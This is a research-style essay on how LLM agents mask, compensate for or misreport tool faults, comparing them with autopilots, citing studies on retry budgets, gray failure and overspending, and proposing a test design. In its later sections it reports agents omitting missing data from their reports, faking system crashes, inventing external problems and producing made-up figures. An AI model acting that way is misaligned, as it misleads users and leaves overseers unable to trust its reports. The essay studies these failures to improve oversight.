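The failure of an evening digest in Wu's system is the best real example of an agent failing as the autopilots did. The main model had stopped working, so the assistant switched its jobs to a backup provider with a free quota. The daytime jobs used up the quota, and the digest then failed two evenings in a row. The user received only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" because three layers of software had each dropped part of the explanation.

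In this case, a backup compensated for a fault until its limited quota suddenly ran out. Wu does not report how good the daytime output was, but the jobs were evidently still getting answers from the backup. Monitoring the remaining quota would have given warning while everything still worked.

Designers can explicitly limit how much an agent compensates for faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) gives an agent separate budgets for retries, new plans, substitute tools, stronger models, time and money. Failed recovery attempts also use up budget. Because the budgets are separate, an agent can have plenty of money left but no substitute tool, so a single figure for its remaining margin could mislead.

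A calculation shows how retries hide a worsening fault. Suppose each call to a tool fails at random with the probability in the first column, and the agent can try up to four times. A task fails only if all four attempts fail.

| Calls that fail | Tasks that fail | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 1.1 |
| 30% | 0.8% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 6% | 1.9 |
| 70% | 24% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 66% | 3.4 |

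When the failure rate of the calls triples from 10 to 30 per cent, fewer than one task in a hundred still fails. The number of attempts rises by more than a quarter, so it gives an earlier warning than task failures do. If calls fail even more often, task failures increase gradually. Sudden failure is more likely when the agent draws on a shared reserve, such as the quota, or uses up its alternatives one after another.

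Agents are poor at judging how much reserve they need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models, then replayed them and asked the model at each step whether it could still finish within its budget. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. That rate fell sharply only in the last 20 per cent.

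The experiment involved no broken tools, and stronger models have come out since, but the result suggests that an operator should not rely on the agent's own estimate of its margin. The estimates did have some use, since stopping each run at the first prediction of failure would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the text processing in the failed runs.

Even a separate check on the reserve can measure the wrong thing. For three months, a weekly health report in Wu's system listed the main model as working, when the check behind it had been testing the last backup in the chain.

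### Where the comparison with autopilots breaks down

An agent, unlike an autopilot, may have no fixed limit. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents of agents overspending, from 21 software projects. An agent that retries a call for a few cents at a time can run up thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Some of the frameworks had no spending cap to stop the agent, so the first sign of trouble could be the bill. Khan looked specifically for overspending, so the collection does not show how common it is.

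Agents also often do worse work as soon as a fault appears. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), researchers introduced faults into tools that agents reached through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Between 88 and 97 per cent of runs still finished, depending on the model and software, but among runs that finished both with and without faults, the score for completing the task fell by 57 per cent. This is gray failure rather than successful compensation, and an operator would have to check the work to notice it, because the number of completed runs would change little.

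Evidence is mixed on whether agents' success rates fall smoothly as tasks get longer or stay high and then drop. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine mostly small or older models on artificial tasks of increasing length. If every step has the same chance r of being right, a task with H steps succeeds with probability r^H, which falls smoothly as H grows. This kind of curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success stayed high up to some length and then dropped.

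A sudden drop in an agent's success rate is not enough to show that something was masking a fault. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87 per cent of eight-step tasks in which it had to follow a hidden chain of links. If the chance of error at each step were constant, doubling the number of steps would square the success rate, giving 76 per cent at 16 steps. The model succeeded in only 13 per cent, although no tool was broken and nothing was compensating for a fault.

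Average performance can decline smoothly even when each agent fails suddenly. Suppose ten agents work perfectly until they fail completely, one each day from day 21 to day 30. Their average performance falls by ten percentage points a day, which looks gradual. Mittal's smooth curves are also averages, taken over tasks that either succeeded or failed.

The biggest difference is that an agent can explain what it did. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) points out that when a language model handles each failure itself, its reasoning about the recovery appears in the record of the run. A more rigid workflow in the same study skipped a step in 3 of 19 scenarios and finished with no error or warning. The study's own system logs every change of route and formally escalates when no route is left, which is close to Bainbridge's demand that automation fail obviously.

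But an agent's report to the user may omit the fault. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) describes a test by Huang and colleagues in which the log showed the results of a narrow search, but the results of the broader search needed to answer the user's question had never arrived. None of 200 reports by GPT-5.5 mentioned the missing data, with or without a prompt asking for honesty. Rocchia added a structured record of unresolved problems, but it mirrored the report.

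Agents can also invent faults. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a study by Rodriguez and colleagues in which agents given impossible constraints made up external problems and faked system crashes. Training may also change how honest agents' reports are, since *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) found that models' admissions of failure were unstable under reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. An agent's report is generated text, so it isn't a direct effect of the correction in the way that the angle of a control wheel is. A count of retries and fallbacks from the surrounding software is therefore better evidence than the agent's account.

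An agent that has run out of alternatives can also report false results, such as a made-up figure, and the user may see no failure at all. In this respect an agent could be worse than an autopilot that masks a fault, because the autopilot cannot make the wings look level after it has lost control.

### A test that could settle the question

A decisive test would need a fault that gets worse in steps while the agent still has ways around it. For example, an agent could prepare a sales report every day for 50 days, with five ways to obtain the correct figures. Every ten days, one of these routes would stop working, beginning with the easiest. After each report, the researchers would record four things:

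- whether the figures were correct
- how many working routes remained
- how many calls, and how much time and money, the agent had used
- whether the report told the user about the fault and the workaround

The researchers would have to define disclosure before the test to avoid the circular reasoning that Norman's argument risked. They would also need runs without faults to separate the effect of the broken routes from ordinary aging.

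| Type of failure | Quality of the reports | Effort | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Steady until the routes run out | Rises beforehand | Nothing until the end |
| Disclosed compensation | Steady until the routes run out | Rises beforehand | Each workaround as it happens |
| Gradual decline | Falls a little with each lost route | May rise or stay level | Depends on the agent |
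| Accepted bad data | Falls at an early fault | Hardly changes | Nothing |

The agent cannot get the right figures once the last route is removed, so a collapse on day 50 would prove little by itself. The useful evidence would be whether quality stayed steady until then, and whether the agent then admitted failure or invented a total. A second version could make the routes less accurate instead of removing them, so that quality could decline gradually. The researchers should examine each run separately, since averages can hide sudden failures.

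No study found so far meets all these conditions, but several include parts of the design. Kaynar and colleagues gave their agents other routes to the answer, but in separate tasks, and each of Kraishan's faults occurred only once. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) comes closer to a worsening fault, with four severity levels, from no failures to about 25 to 30 per cent of tool calls failing.

*Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) varied how much of the damaged information later stages could work out again for themselves. Accuracy after a fault was 23 to 39 percentage points higher at the highest level than at the lowest, depending on the model. Researchers can therefore set and measure the number of alternatives. To complete the test, they would have to reduce that number gradually during a long run and check what the agent tells its user after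 each reduction.
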